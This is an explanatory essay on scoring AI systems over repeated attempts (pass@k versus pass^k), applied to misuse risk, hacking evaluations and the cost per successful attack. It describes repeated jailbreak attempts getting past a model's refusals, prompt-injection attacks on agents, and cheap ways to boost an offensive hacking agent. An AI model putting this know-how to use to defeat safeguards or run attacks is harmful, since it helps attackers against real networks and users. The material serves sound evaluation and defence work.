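# One success in many tries or success every time: how repeated attempts change the assessment of AI risk

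## Two ways to score the same system

An AI system built on a language model may succeed at a task on one run and fail at the same task on the next, because the model chooses its words partly at random and small early differences grow. Evaluators therefore run the system many times on each task and summarize the results in a single score. Different sensible ways of calculating that score can give very different results.

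If a system succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is 97%, and the chance that all ten work is about six in a million. Even a system that succeeds 90% of the time gets through ten attempts without a failure only 35% of the time. An employer would find the 30% system useless, but someone who can try ten times and needs only one success would find it close to dependable. The choice between these two measures matters for judging AI risk because a person who wants to misuse an AI system may be able to try ten times, or a thousand, and throw the failures away.

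### Three measures and their origins

An attempt, or run, is one independent try by an AI system at a task, from a fresh start to success, failure or a set limit. The single-attempt success rate, or pass@1, is the share of attempts that succeed. Best-of-k success, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. All-k success, or pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the chance that every one of k attempts succeeds.

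Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k, so:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

| Single-attempt success rate | Best-of-10 success | All-10 success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | one in ten billion |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90% |

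Best-of-k success comes from research on code generation, where a computer can run a candidate program and check what it does. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned line-by-line descriptions of programs into code. Letting the system search through alternative versions, with up to 100 compilations per program, raised its success rate from 25.6% to 44.7%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) applied the pass@k measure from that work to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

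All-k success is a newer measure that comes from tests of agents. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a database or a command line and reacting to the results. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had agents handle shop orders and airline bookings for simulated customers, under a written company policy. They argued that pass@k suits the "discovery" of solutions but that customer service calls for "reliability and consistency", for which they proposed pass^k. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of its attempts at the retail tasks, but its all-8 success was about 25%.

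Newer models still show the gap. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for coding agents, reports that scores fall two- to threefold when agents must succeed in all three attempts rather than at least one. But in one group of analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had identical scores on both measures, which means that it succeeded in all three attempts on every task it solved at all.

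### Estimating the measures from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows p. An evaluator runs the system n times on a task, counts c successes, and has to estimate from there. The standard estimators, with C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n, are:

- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Both formulas are based on every possible group of k runs out of the n on record. C(n − c, k) of those groups contain only failures, so the first formula gives the share of groups with at least one success. C(c, k) of them contain only successes, and the second formula gives their share. Chen and colleagues proved that the pass@k estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated evaluations. They drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

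Estimating all-k success by raising the observed success rate to the kth power, (c/n)^k, can greatly overstate it when k is close to n. The explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) gives this shortcut as the formula. The error is small in its own example, with 70 successes in 100 runs and k = 3, where the shortcut gives 34.3% and the proper estimator gives 33.9%. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, has an example with 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 8, where the estimator gives 2.2% and the shortcut would give about 17%.

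Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the shortcut amounts to drawing runs from the record with replacement, so one lucky run can count several times even though reusing it adds no new evidence. Raising c/n to a high power also magnifies upward errors more than downward ones, so the shortcut is too high on average. If the true success rate is 80%, the true chance that eight runs all succeed is 17%. Over many evaluations of ten runs each, the proper estimator averages 17% and the shortcut averages 29%.

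With only ten runs, however, one more success can change the proper estimator's result sharply. Eight successes give 2.2%, nine give 20% and ten give 100%. *AgentWorld* presents its 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten runs are weak evidence for that claim.

The corresponding shortcut for best-of-k success, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, has the opposite bias and is too low on average. Underestimating is the worse error when checking a model for dangerous abilities. If no run succeeds, the estimate is zero for every k, but as Milletarì and Kundu note, the true probability may not be zero. For example, a system with a 5% success rate will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

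Published scores are averages over many tasks, so putting them into these formulas can give wrong predictions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software problems, with ten runs per problem for each set-up. One agent had an average pass@1 of 34.4%, from which the formulas would predict a best-of-5 success of 88% and an all-5 success of 0.5%. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent nearly always solved some problems and nearly never solved others, and extra tries change little on either kind. Success over repeated tries therefore has to be calculated for each task first and then averaged.

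One measure can also improve while the other barely changes. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. In banking support, the single-attempt success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but over the whole benchmark the two versions scored almost the same at best-of-20. The training seems mostly to have made the model more dependable at tasks it could already sometimes solve, so an office would notice the improvement at once, but a user with twenty tries per task hardly would.

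### Who keeps the best result and who pays for each failure

Some practitioners regard pass@k as close to cheating. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker, who works on AI agents at Amazon Web Services, calls it "exponentially forgiving". For example, a twenty-sided die that "passes" on one face has a 99.4% chance of passing at least once in 100 rolls. Brooker observes that people whose agent works once in ten tries do not feel well served. But he accepts pass@k for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop.

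The right score depends on whether the user can discard failed attempts. A mathematician can do so when an AI system searches for a proof and a program checks each candidate. Ninety-nine wrong proofs use some computing time, but the hundredth, if correct, is worth as much as if it had come first. An airline can't discard its failures, because nine correct refunds don't help a tenth customer whose refund is wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI developer Anthropic, makes the same distinction, using pass@k where one success matters and pass^k where consistency is essential.

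Both payoffs can apply to attackers and honest users alike. The proof search needs only one success and is harmless, while a long fraud can require success as consistently as a call centre does. Suppose a swindler has an AI system impersonate a business contact over 200 messages, and one unconvincing message ends the fraud. If each message is convincing with probability 99%, the fraud reaches the end only 13% of the time. But if the swindler tries twenty victims with the same odds for each, the chance that at least one fraud reaches the end is 94%. Every message to a given victim has to work, but the fraud doesn't have to work on every victim, so the right measure depends on whether a try means a message or a victim.

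When an attacker and a defender are scored on the same k attempts, the attacker's best-of-k success rate is exactly one minus the defender's all-k success rate. A defence that stops 90% of attacks stops ten in a row 35% of the time, so the attacker gets through at least once in the other 65%. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep to security rules when malicious content reaches them through documents, tools and other people's notes. Across 14 models, attacks succeeded in 26.9% of runs without an active user and in 41.1% with one. The paper also reports pass^k, because a defending agent has to hold every time.

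### "Lucky once"

An old maxim holds that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. A famous version comes from the Provisional IRA, a paramilitary group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984 it blew up part of the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and many of her ministers were staying. Five people died, but Thatcher was unhurt. In a statement reprinted by the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016), the IRA told her that "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always".

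In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson applied the same idea to computer security. He supposes a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, an imagined IRA attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, can test for 10 million. After a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found a great many, but probably not Paddy's. (Anderson puts Brian's chance of having found it at 10%. His own figures imply 1%, which strengthens the argument.) The asymmetry arises because Brian has to find every bug while Paddy needs only one that Brian has missed, and it has little to do with persistence over time. Anderson's possible solutions therefore reduce the number of bugs Brian has to find, either by fixing a whole class of bugs at once or by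 making the critical part of the program small enough for testers to find every bug in it.

The maxim sounds like plain arithmetic, but it contains four assumptions, and the Brighton bombing itself did not satisfy them all.

- Tries are cheap. The IRA spent about two years planning and got one try. An attempt by an AI system can cost far less, though the figure that counts is the expected cost per success, failures included.
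- The attacker can recognise success. A bomb leaves no doubt. A person holding fifty AI-written plans, one of them sound, may have no means of telling which.
- Failure carries no penalty. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* notes that police caught the bomber and that he went to prison. They arrested four other IRA members with him in June 1985, and that team got no second chance. Defenders who notice a failed attempt can end the series, and hence security people also quote the maxim in reverse: the defender needs only one detection.
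- One success is enough. For an assassination it is. The IRA's larger aim was British withdrawal, and it is far from obvious that Thatcher's death would have brought that about.

Where one of these fails, the k in the formula shrinks, or best-of-k success stops being the right measure altogether.

### How evaluators test for danger

Whether the assumptions hold depends on the attacker and the target. Security researchers describe both in a threat model, which states who attacks, what they want, which targets they accept and what resources they have. Aleksandrov and colleagues derived each part of their benchmark from a threat model, with a list of what the agent had to protect, what it was allowed to do and what would count as a violation.

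Evaluators commonly use two kinds of test for hacking skills. In a capture-the-flag task, the AI system has to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag, by exploiting a weakness in a program or computer. A cyber range is a whole simulated network in which the system has to complete many linked steps, sometimes against active defenders. Both kinds of test usually have the maxim's assumptions built in. A flag makes success unmistakable, and after a failure the evaluator resets the machines and starts again, which the owner of a real network would not do.

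Outside the laboratory, developers also try to stop misuse of a model with safeguards, which include refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring and account controls. These can lower the chance that any one attempt works, and can also reduce the number of attempts, for instance by closing the account. How strong they need to be depends on the developer's safety framework, a published document that commits the company to stronger protection once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. A typical threshold is the ability to give substantial help to somebody building a biological weapon, or to carry out a serious cyberattack without human guidance. Unless the framework specifies a success rate and a number of tries, a threshold based on what a model "can" do covers both a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts and one that succeeds every time.

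## How far repeated attempts raise the chance of one success

Suppose an AI system succeeds on 5% of its attempts across 100 tasks, and an attacker can try each task 50 times. If the system has a 5% chance on every task, its best-of-50 success rate, the expected share of tasks on which it succeeds at least once in 50 tries, is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^50, or about 92%. But the 5% average could also come from five tasks on which the system always succeeds and 95 on which it never does. The best-of-50 success rate is then 5%, and more tries would not raise it. Other mixtures with the same average give rates between 5% and 92%.

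| Where the 5% average comes from | Best-of-50 success |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks at 5% | 92% |
| 50 tasks at 10%, 50 at zero | 50% |
| 10 tasks at 50%, 90 at zero | 10% |
| 5 tasks at 100%, 95 at zero | 5% |

The reason is that, with many tries, each further increase in a task's single-attempt success rate adds less to the chance of at least one success. With 50 tries, raising the rate from zero to 5% adds 92 percentage points to best-of-50 success, and raising it from 5% to 10% adds only seven more. If two tasks start at 5% and one loses five points while the other gains five, the average single-attempt rate stays the same but the average best-of-50 success falls. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave function of p whenever k is greater than one, and the average of a concave function is never higher than the function of the average. So for a fixed average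 single-attempt rate, best-of-k success is highest when all tasks are equally hard for the system, and any variation between tasks lowers it. It can't fall below the single-attempt average, which is the bottom row of the table.

By contrast, the chance that all k attempts succeed is higher than the simple formula predicts, because p^k is convex. The coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues measured therefore succeeded at least once in five attempts less often than the formula predicts, and succeeded in all five much more often.

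Variation between tasks has the opposite effect when an attacker will accept success on any task. If the attacker tries each of twenty tasks once and the average success rate is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 64% when every task has a 5% rate, and 100% when one task always succeeds and the other nineteen never do. Variation makes a determined attacker less likely, on average, to reach one particular target, but it doesn't protect a group of targets if the attacker needs only one.

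### Failures with a common cause

Another attempt helps when the last one failed through bad luck, but it does little when the cause persists across attempts, such as missing knowledge, a broken tool or a prompt that leads the model to the same wrong plan each time.

Suppose one in five wordings of a request leads the model to a plan that succeeds 25% of the time, and the other four always fail. A first attempt with a randomly chosen wording then succeeds 5% of the time. Someone who keeps that wording for all fifty attempts has only a 20% chance of at least one success, because there is an 80% chance that they chose a wording that always fails. Picking a new wording at random for each attempt raises the chance to 92%. Switching to another model or set of tools can help in the same way, by making it less likely that one fault ruins every attempt.

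But varying the attempts can also lower the chance of a success. If a user already has a wording that works 5% of the time and uses half of the fifty attempts on wordings that never work, the chance of at least one success drops from 92% to 72%. Changing the set-up helps protect against a shared fault that the user doesn't know about.

Recent results on SRE-Bench show how much failures can differ in this respect. The benchmark, introduced in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. It has 262 compiled programs with six tasks each. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these are versions of 19 privately developed programs, and OpenAI counts a version as solved only if the model completes all six tasks.

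The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the share of programs that two models solved in a single attempt and within four. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four, which left about 82 programs unsolved. If it had had the same chance of solving every program on each attempt, it would have solved 96% within four and left ten unsolved. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, which left two unsolved.

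Judging by these scores, when a first attempt failed, at least one of three more attempts succeeded about 29% of the time for Sol and 93% of the time for Astra. Most of Astra's first failures were therefore due to chance, whereas Sol usually kept failing programs it had failed the first time. The percentages are approximate because OpenAI reports the best score at any reasoning setting, so the single-attempt and four-attempt figures may come from different settings. Since Astra left only two programs unsolved, it must have solved at least 80 of the 82 that Sol never solved. Someone stuck on one of those 80 would probably have gained far more by switching to Astra than by trying Sol a fifth time.

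Readers can misread such results if they don't know how many attempts each score allows. OpenAI's announcement lists Astra's 88.0% on SRE-Bench and a 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in a browser component, close together. The SRE-Bench score comes from single attempts, while the system card explains that the ExploitBench score pools five attempts per flaw and gives full credit if any of them succeeds completely.

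### Ten thousand tries per task

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of repetition on this scale. It gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each of 100 to 150 problems in mathematics and programming, and up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt.

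The gains were large, but far smaller than equal odds on every task would have produced.

| Model and tasks | Single-attempt success | Tries | Best-of-k success | Prediction from equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software faults | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | about 86% |

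The Pythia models, a family of small research models, solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 tries each. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code. If so, the failures had a common cause that more tries would not remove.

Brown and colleagues also found that best-of-k success often followed a regular curve, which they wrote as

- c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

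where c is the share of tasks solved within k tries and a and b are constants fitted to the data, both negative when success rises towards 100%. Once most tasks are solved, this means that the share still unsolved shrinks as a power of k, so that each tenfold increase in tries divides it by roughly the same factor. The fit was looser on some tasks, particularly a set of formal proofs.

The power law is odd because no single task follows it. If a task has a 10% success rate, the chance that every try fails is 35% after ten tries and 0.003% after a hundred. This decline is exponential, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests to commercial and open models, and found exponential decline on each one and a power law only in the average.

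Their explanation is the spread of success rates between tasks. After k tries, the tasks still unsolved are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k. The average curve at large k therefore depends on how many tasks have success rates close to zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average failure rate after k tries is

- ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

The share of tasks still unsolved is 9% after ten tries, 1% after a hundred and 0.1% after a thousand. Each tenfold increase in tries cuts that share by about nine-tenths, even though the chance of failing every try falls exponentially for each individual task.

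More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of tasks is proportional to p^(b−1) when p, the chance of success per try, is near zero, then the average failure rate after k tries falls in proportion to k^(−b), for any positive b. They also proved the converse under mild conditions. A small b means many tasks are nearly impossible for the system. Making ten times as many tries cuts the failure rate to a tenth if b = 1, but only to about half if b = 0.3.

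An exception supports the explanation. In 2024 experiments by John Hughes and colleagues on harmful requests, the resistance of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, fell faster than any power law. Attackers got past its refusals on every request within the allowed number of tries, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the fall in average resistance. A smooth average curve for a set of harmful requests is so poor a guide to any one of them because some may succeed within a few tries, while others may still be refused after thousands.

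### Predicting many tries from a few

Evaluators can rarely run each task 10,000 times, so they want to use ten or a hundred runs to predict the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the obvious method, extending a straight line through the measured scores on logarithmic axes, can give badly wrong predictions. The points on the line all come from the same runs, so they aren't independent evidence. The power law that the line assumes may also not hold, or may hold only for numbers of attempts far beyond the data. Some of the extended lines predicted success rates above 100%.

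Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how success rates vary between tasks. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, and choose the parameters that best explain the observed counts of successes and attempts. They then average 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, over the fitted curve. They give most of the runs to the hardest tasks, because distinguishing a task with a 25% success rate from one with a 75% rate adds almost nothing to a prediction for a thousand tries. When they compared different methods' predictions with results from 10,000 real runs per task, on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, theirs came closest across models and datasets.

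The method assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. It could therefore underestimate how often people succeed if they study each failure and adjust the next attempt, as a capable attacker might.

It also relies on the beta curve in a region where the data don't constrain it. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n runs per task do not, in general, determine best-of-k success for any k above n, however many tasks the evaluator adds. With one run per task, even a million tasks give only the average success rate. If that average is 5%, best-of-50 success could be anything from 5% to 92%, as in the example of the 100 tasks. A second run per task shows how often both attempts succeed, which gives the amount of variation between tasks. Each further run gives the next moment of the distribution of success rates,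 and best-of-k success depends on the first k moments.

The remaining uncertainty can be large. Singh and Singh used the CodeContests results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta, which never solved 87 of the 140 problems in 10,000 tries at each. They calculated that an evaluator with 16 runs per problem, even with an unlimited supply of similar problems, could only have placed best-of-1,000 success between about 22% and 50%. The success rates observed over all 10,000 runs give 29%. With 64 runs per problem, the range narrowed almost to a single value, though some uncertainty remained on other sets of problems.

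The paper also reports a case in which the beta curve badly underestimated the failure rate. On a set of 127 school mathematics problems, the same model had a success rate above 20% on all but one problem, and on that one it succeeded 13 times in 10,000. A beta curve fitted to 64 runs per problem put the average failure rate after 1,000 tries at 0.001%, when the true figure was probably about 0.2%. This two-hundredfold error changes the estimate of best-of-1,000 success only from 99.8% to 99.999%, so it matters little for estimating the average danger. It matters much more to anyone concerned with the one hard problem, on which the model would still have about a 27% chance of failing all 1,000 tries.

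Sol's SRE-Bench scores of 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four are likewise compatible with a success rate anywhere from 69% to nearly 100% within 100 attempts. Sol might have had no chance of solving the 82 programs it left unsolved, or roughly a one-in-ten chance per attempt on each.

### What zero successes show

One hundred failures in a row are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n failures in a row, equal to 5% and solving for p gives the standard 95% upper bound on the true success rate:

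- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For n = 100 failures in a row, the upper bound on the true success rate is just under 3%. If the true rate were higher than that, a run of 100 failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate may well be much lower, or zero, but at 3%, another 100 tries would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. For any n, an evaluator who sees only n failures can't rule out that an attacker with n more tries would very probably succeed.

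| Failures with no success | Upper bound on single-attempt success | Best-of-100 success at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

An evaluator needs about 58 × k runs without a success to show, with the same confidence, that an attacker with k tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding. For 100 tries, that is about 5,840 runs. The result in the last row of the table would therefore satisfy most people worried about an attacker with 100 tries, but a rate of 0.03% could still matter for behaviour that might appear in any of millions of conversations.

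Error bars can mislead when no run succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual formula for the standard error then gives exactly zero. A chart of ten failed attempts would report 0% plus or minus 0%, which looks certain, even though the data are consistent with a success rate of 26%.

The bound also applies only to the set-up the evaluator tested. If a faulty tool caused all 100 failures, the model might succeed on its first try once the tool is repaired. A better prompt, a newer model or a larger budget within each attempt could have the same effect.

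### Both scores in a test of hacking skills

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, assessed Astra with OpenAI before Astra's release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten long scenarios. In each scenario, the model must plan and carry out a whole simulated attack and recover from its own mistakes. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. Sol had averaged 27% and, according to OpenAI's system card, succeeded at least once on six.

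Astra succeeded in more scenarios than Sol and had a higher success rate in them. If the scenarios without a success count as zero, Astra averaged about 66% on the nine where it succeeded at least once, and Sol about 45% on its six. The higher rate would matter a great deal to a user with one try but much less to a patient attacker, because five tries at 45% already give a 95% chance of success. The attacker gains mainly from the three additional scenarios, which can't be identified from the average score alone.

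Irregular doesn't give the number of runs per scenario, so it's unclear how much can be concluded from the one remaining failure. The 95% upper confidence bound on that scenario's success rate per run would be 45% after five failed runs with no successes, and 14% after twenty.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a second set of tests, which uses real software and devices such as databases and mobile phones. Irregular plants no weaknesses in them and doesn't tell the model where to look, but it checks success with a hidden flag, as in a capture-the-flag task. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty before any model tries them. Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones.

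Astra scored better on Hard than on Medium challenges, which suggests that the predictions are rough. Irregular warns that a single result can depend on variation between runs or on the path a model happens to find, and it judges a model by the whole set of challenges.

Zero successes on the Elite challenges is particularly weak evidence, because there are only seven. Even if those seven were a random sample of all challenges at that level, a model that could solve a third of them all would miss all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, one with all its defences in place. But Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in OpenAI's own tests, which used other targets and let it work for many hours with up to 64 helper agents.

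## What one success costs

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can pay for the failures as well as the success. The expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, accounts for both. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends reporting it alongside the success rate. If a model solves a task in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, a success costs $100 on average. Many attackers can afford that, even though the success rate may make the task look almost out of reach.

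The cost depends on the success rate p, the cost of a successful run C_s and the cost of a failed run C_f. An attacker who keeps trying until one attempt works will fail (1 − p)/p times on average first, so:

- expected cost per success = C_s + C_f × (1 − p)/p

This equals the average cost of a run divided by p. Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model. The costs of failed runs in the table follow from the other figures.

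| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Successful run | Failed run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $3.83 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $41.61 | about $965 |

Failed runs usually cost more because a successful run ends when the model reaches its goal, while a failed one tends to continue until the evaluator's limit. Irregular set the limit at 100 steps for the first challenge and 1,000 for the second. In the second, a failed run cost almost six times as much as a successful one, and all but about $7 of the $965 pays for failed runs.

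The $224 figure for the first challenge is an average, so an attacker who budgets exactly that much has only about a 64% chance of success. Half of attackers would succeed within about $156, but a 95% chance requires about $670. When the success rate per attempt is low, a 95% chance requires roughly three times the average cost.

The estimates may be very uncertain. Irregular doesn't publish the number of runs, but one success in 24 would give the 4.16% rate. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000. Five successes in 120 runs would give the same rate but narrow the cost range to roughly $400 to $3,000.

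Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when a success costs this little. It makes an exception for operations where a failed attempt would alert the defender, because money is not the main constraint in those cases.

### More attempts or longer ones

An attacker can spend money on more attempts or on a higher limit for each one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied the higher limits with Irregular in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each ran part of its private collection of hacking tests on leading models, some released before November 2025 and some during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words that the model reads or writes) per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and in each turn the model acts and sees the result. Recent models made productive use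 of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow.

The models' success rates on AISI's tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took twice as many additional tokens as the one before. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of the tasks.

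Even so, single runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid an average of about $10 per run, and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, and approached $100 for a few. Neither organisation made enough attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The same 50 million tokens are enough for 25 short attempts. If each has an independent 5% chance, at least one succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. But if the 5% comes from a few tasks that the model always solves, more short attempts add nothing, and the long attempt is the better use of tokens because it can solve tasks that need more than 2 million.

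Some tasks clearly need a large token budget in a single attempt. The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's follow-up study, *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts at 10 million tokens each would use more than three times that amount, and all would probably fail. In the same study, across 289 hacking and software tasks, the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved a task rose with the time a skilled human would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work.

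One weakness of long attempts is that an agent can pursue a bad idea for hours. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, where a program scores every solution and a better one is always possible. They compared each agent's progress with what it would have gained by repeatedly starting over and keeping the best result.

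Their yardstick comes from comparing a user who makes ten independent attempts at a problem with a user who makes one. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first user wins with odds of ten to one. On the Elo scale, used to rate chess players, those odds equal a 400-point lead. Every tenfold increase in the number of independent attempts therefore adds 400 points, whatever the problem.

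Several agents at first improved faster than this within a single session, but at the largest budgets all four were improving more slowly. On a problem about packing shapes, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens between three sessions. The three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, which means winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points, or about 89% of comparisons. None of the problems involved hacking, so the best number of sessions may be quite different for an attacker.

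### When to abandon an attempt

AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on difficult challenges falls and then increases as the limit on each attempt rises. With a very low limit, nearly every run stops before it could have succeeded, so the user pays for many runs and gets almost no successes. A higher limit lets more runs finish. Beyond some point, most of the remaining runs are ones where the model has made a fatal mistake, followed a dead end or met a problem it can't solve, and a higher limit makes these failures more expensive.

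A user who wants the cheapest success should therefore stop an attempt when the next dollar would be more likely to produce a success in a new one. Suppose new attempts produce one success per $200 on average. Each dollar spent on them then has about a 0.5% chance of producing a success, so the current attempt is worth continuing only while its next dollar has at least that chance. The chances for the current attempt and a new one are equal at the lowest point of the cost curve.

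Irregular's second challenge shows how much the spending limit on each run can matter. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average and failed ones about $42. If every successful run cost less than $15, a $15 limit would have kept them all and reduced the cost per success from about $965 to about $350. A $5 limit might have stopped most of them before they succeeded.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured the rising part of the curve. They recorded attempts by DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, at 39 capture-the-flag challenges and calculated how those attempts would have turned out under a lower spending limit.

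| Limit per attempt | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per solved challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 76.1% | $30.43 | $1.03 |
| $2.10 | 86.4% | $48.88 | $1.45 |

The higher limit added the equivalent of four solved challenges for $18.45, or about $4.60 each, roughly four and a half times the average cost under the lower limit. (The totals seem to cover three attempts at every challenge, in which case a single successful attempt cost about a third of the amounts in the last column. The comparison between the limits stays the same.)

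AISI suggests that evaluators plot this curve and look for its lowest point, to avoid overstating what a success costs. The limit at that point suits an attacker who will accept any success. But a curve for a whole set of tasks is an average, and the hardest tasks may need much longer runs. An evaluator who stopped at that limit could miss the kind of task that AISI's models solved only after 10 million tokens. Evaluators may therefore need different limits to estimate the cost of a success and to find out whether a model can do a task at all.

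### Improving an agent for $36

Attackers can also spend money on improving the agent. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, studied this in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). They measured how much an agent could improve with 8 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, which they priced at under $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model that anyone can download and modify, and received no help from people or stronger models. They tested it on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students.

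The researchers compared five ways to spend the money: more attempts, longer attempts, rewriting the prompt after each failure, training the model on its own successes, and redesigning the agent's workflow. The best result was more than 40% above the baseline.

This 40% gain is relative to the agent's single-attempt success rate of 58%, so it brings the rate to about 81%, an increase of 23 percentage points. Part of the improvement comes from trying again, because the baseline counts single attempts while the best result gives credit if any attempt in a series succeeds. But the budget appears to cover all 36 tasks, in which case the eight or so additional successes would have cost less than $5 each.

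Rewriting the prompt worked best. It solved more tasks than plain repetition, even though the budget allowed at most 15 rounds of rewriting, compared with up to 33 repetitions. An attacker who learns from failures can therefore spend less per success than a calculation that assumes independent attempts would predict.

Longer attempts were more expensive, so the budget covered only five attempts per task with a limit of 50 rounds of interaction, compared with 33 with a limit of 20. For an attacker with one attempt, raising the limit stopped helping at 40 rounds. The agent often got stuck repeating the same command, which more rounds couldn't fix.

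The longer of two training runs raised the single-attempt success rate on the development tasks, but it also made the model's attempts more alike, which lowered best-of-k success at larger k. A user with one attempt might therefore want a different version of the model than a user with thirty.

The experiment used an old model and easy tasks, so its success rates are weak evidence about current systems. Its more lasting result is that an evaluator who tests an agent only as supplied may underestimate what an attacker could get it to do for very little money.

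### What the price leaves out

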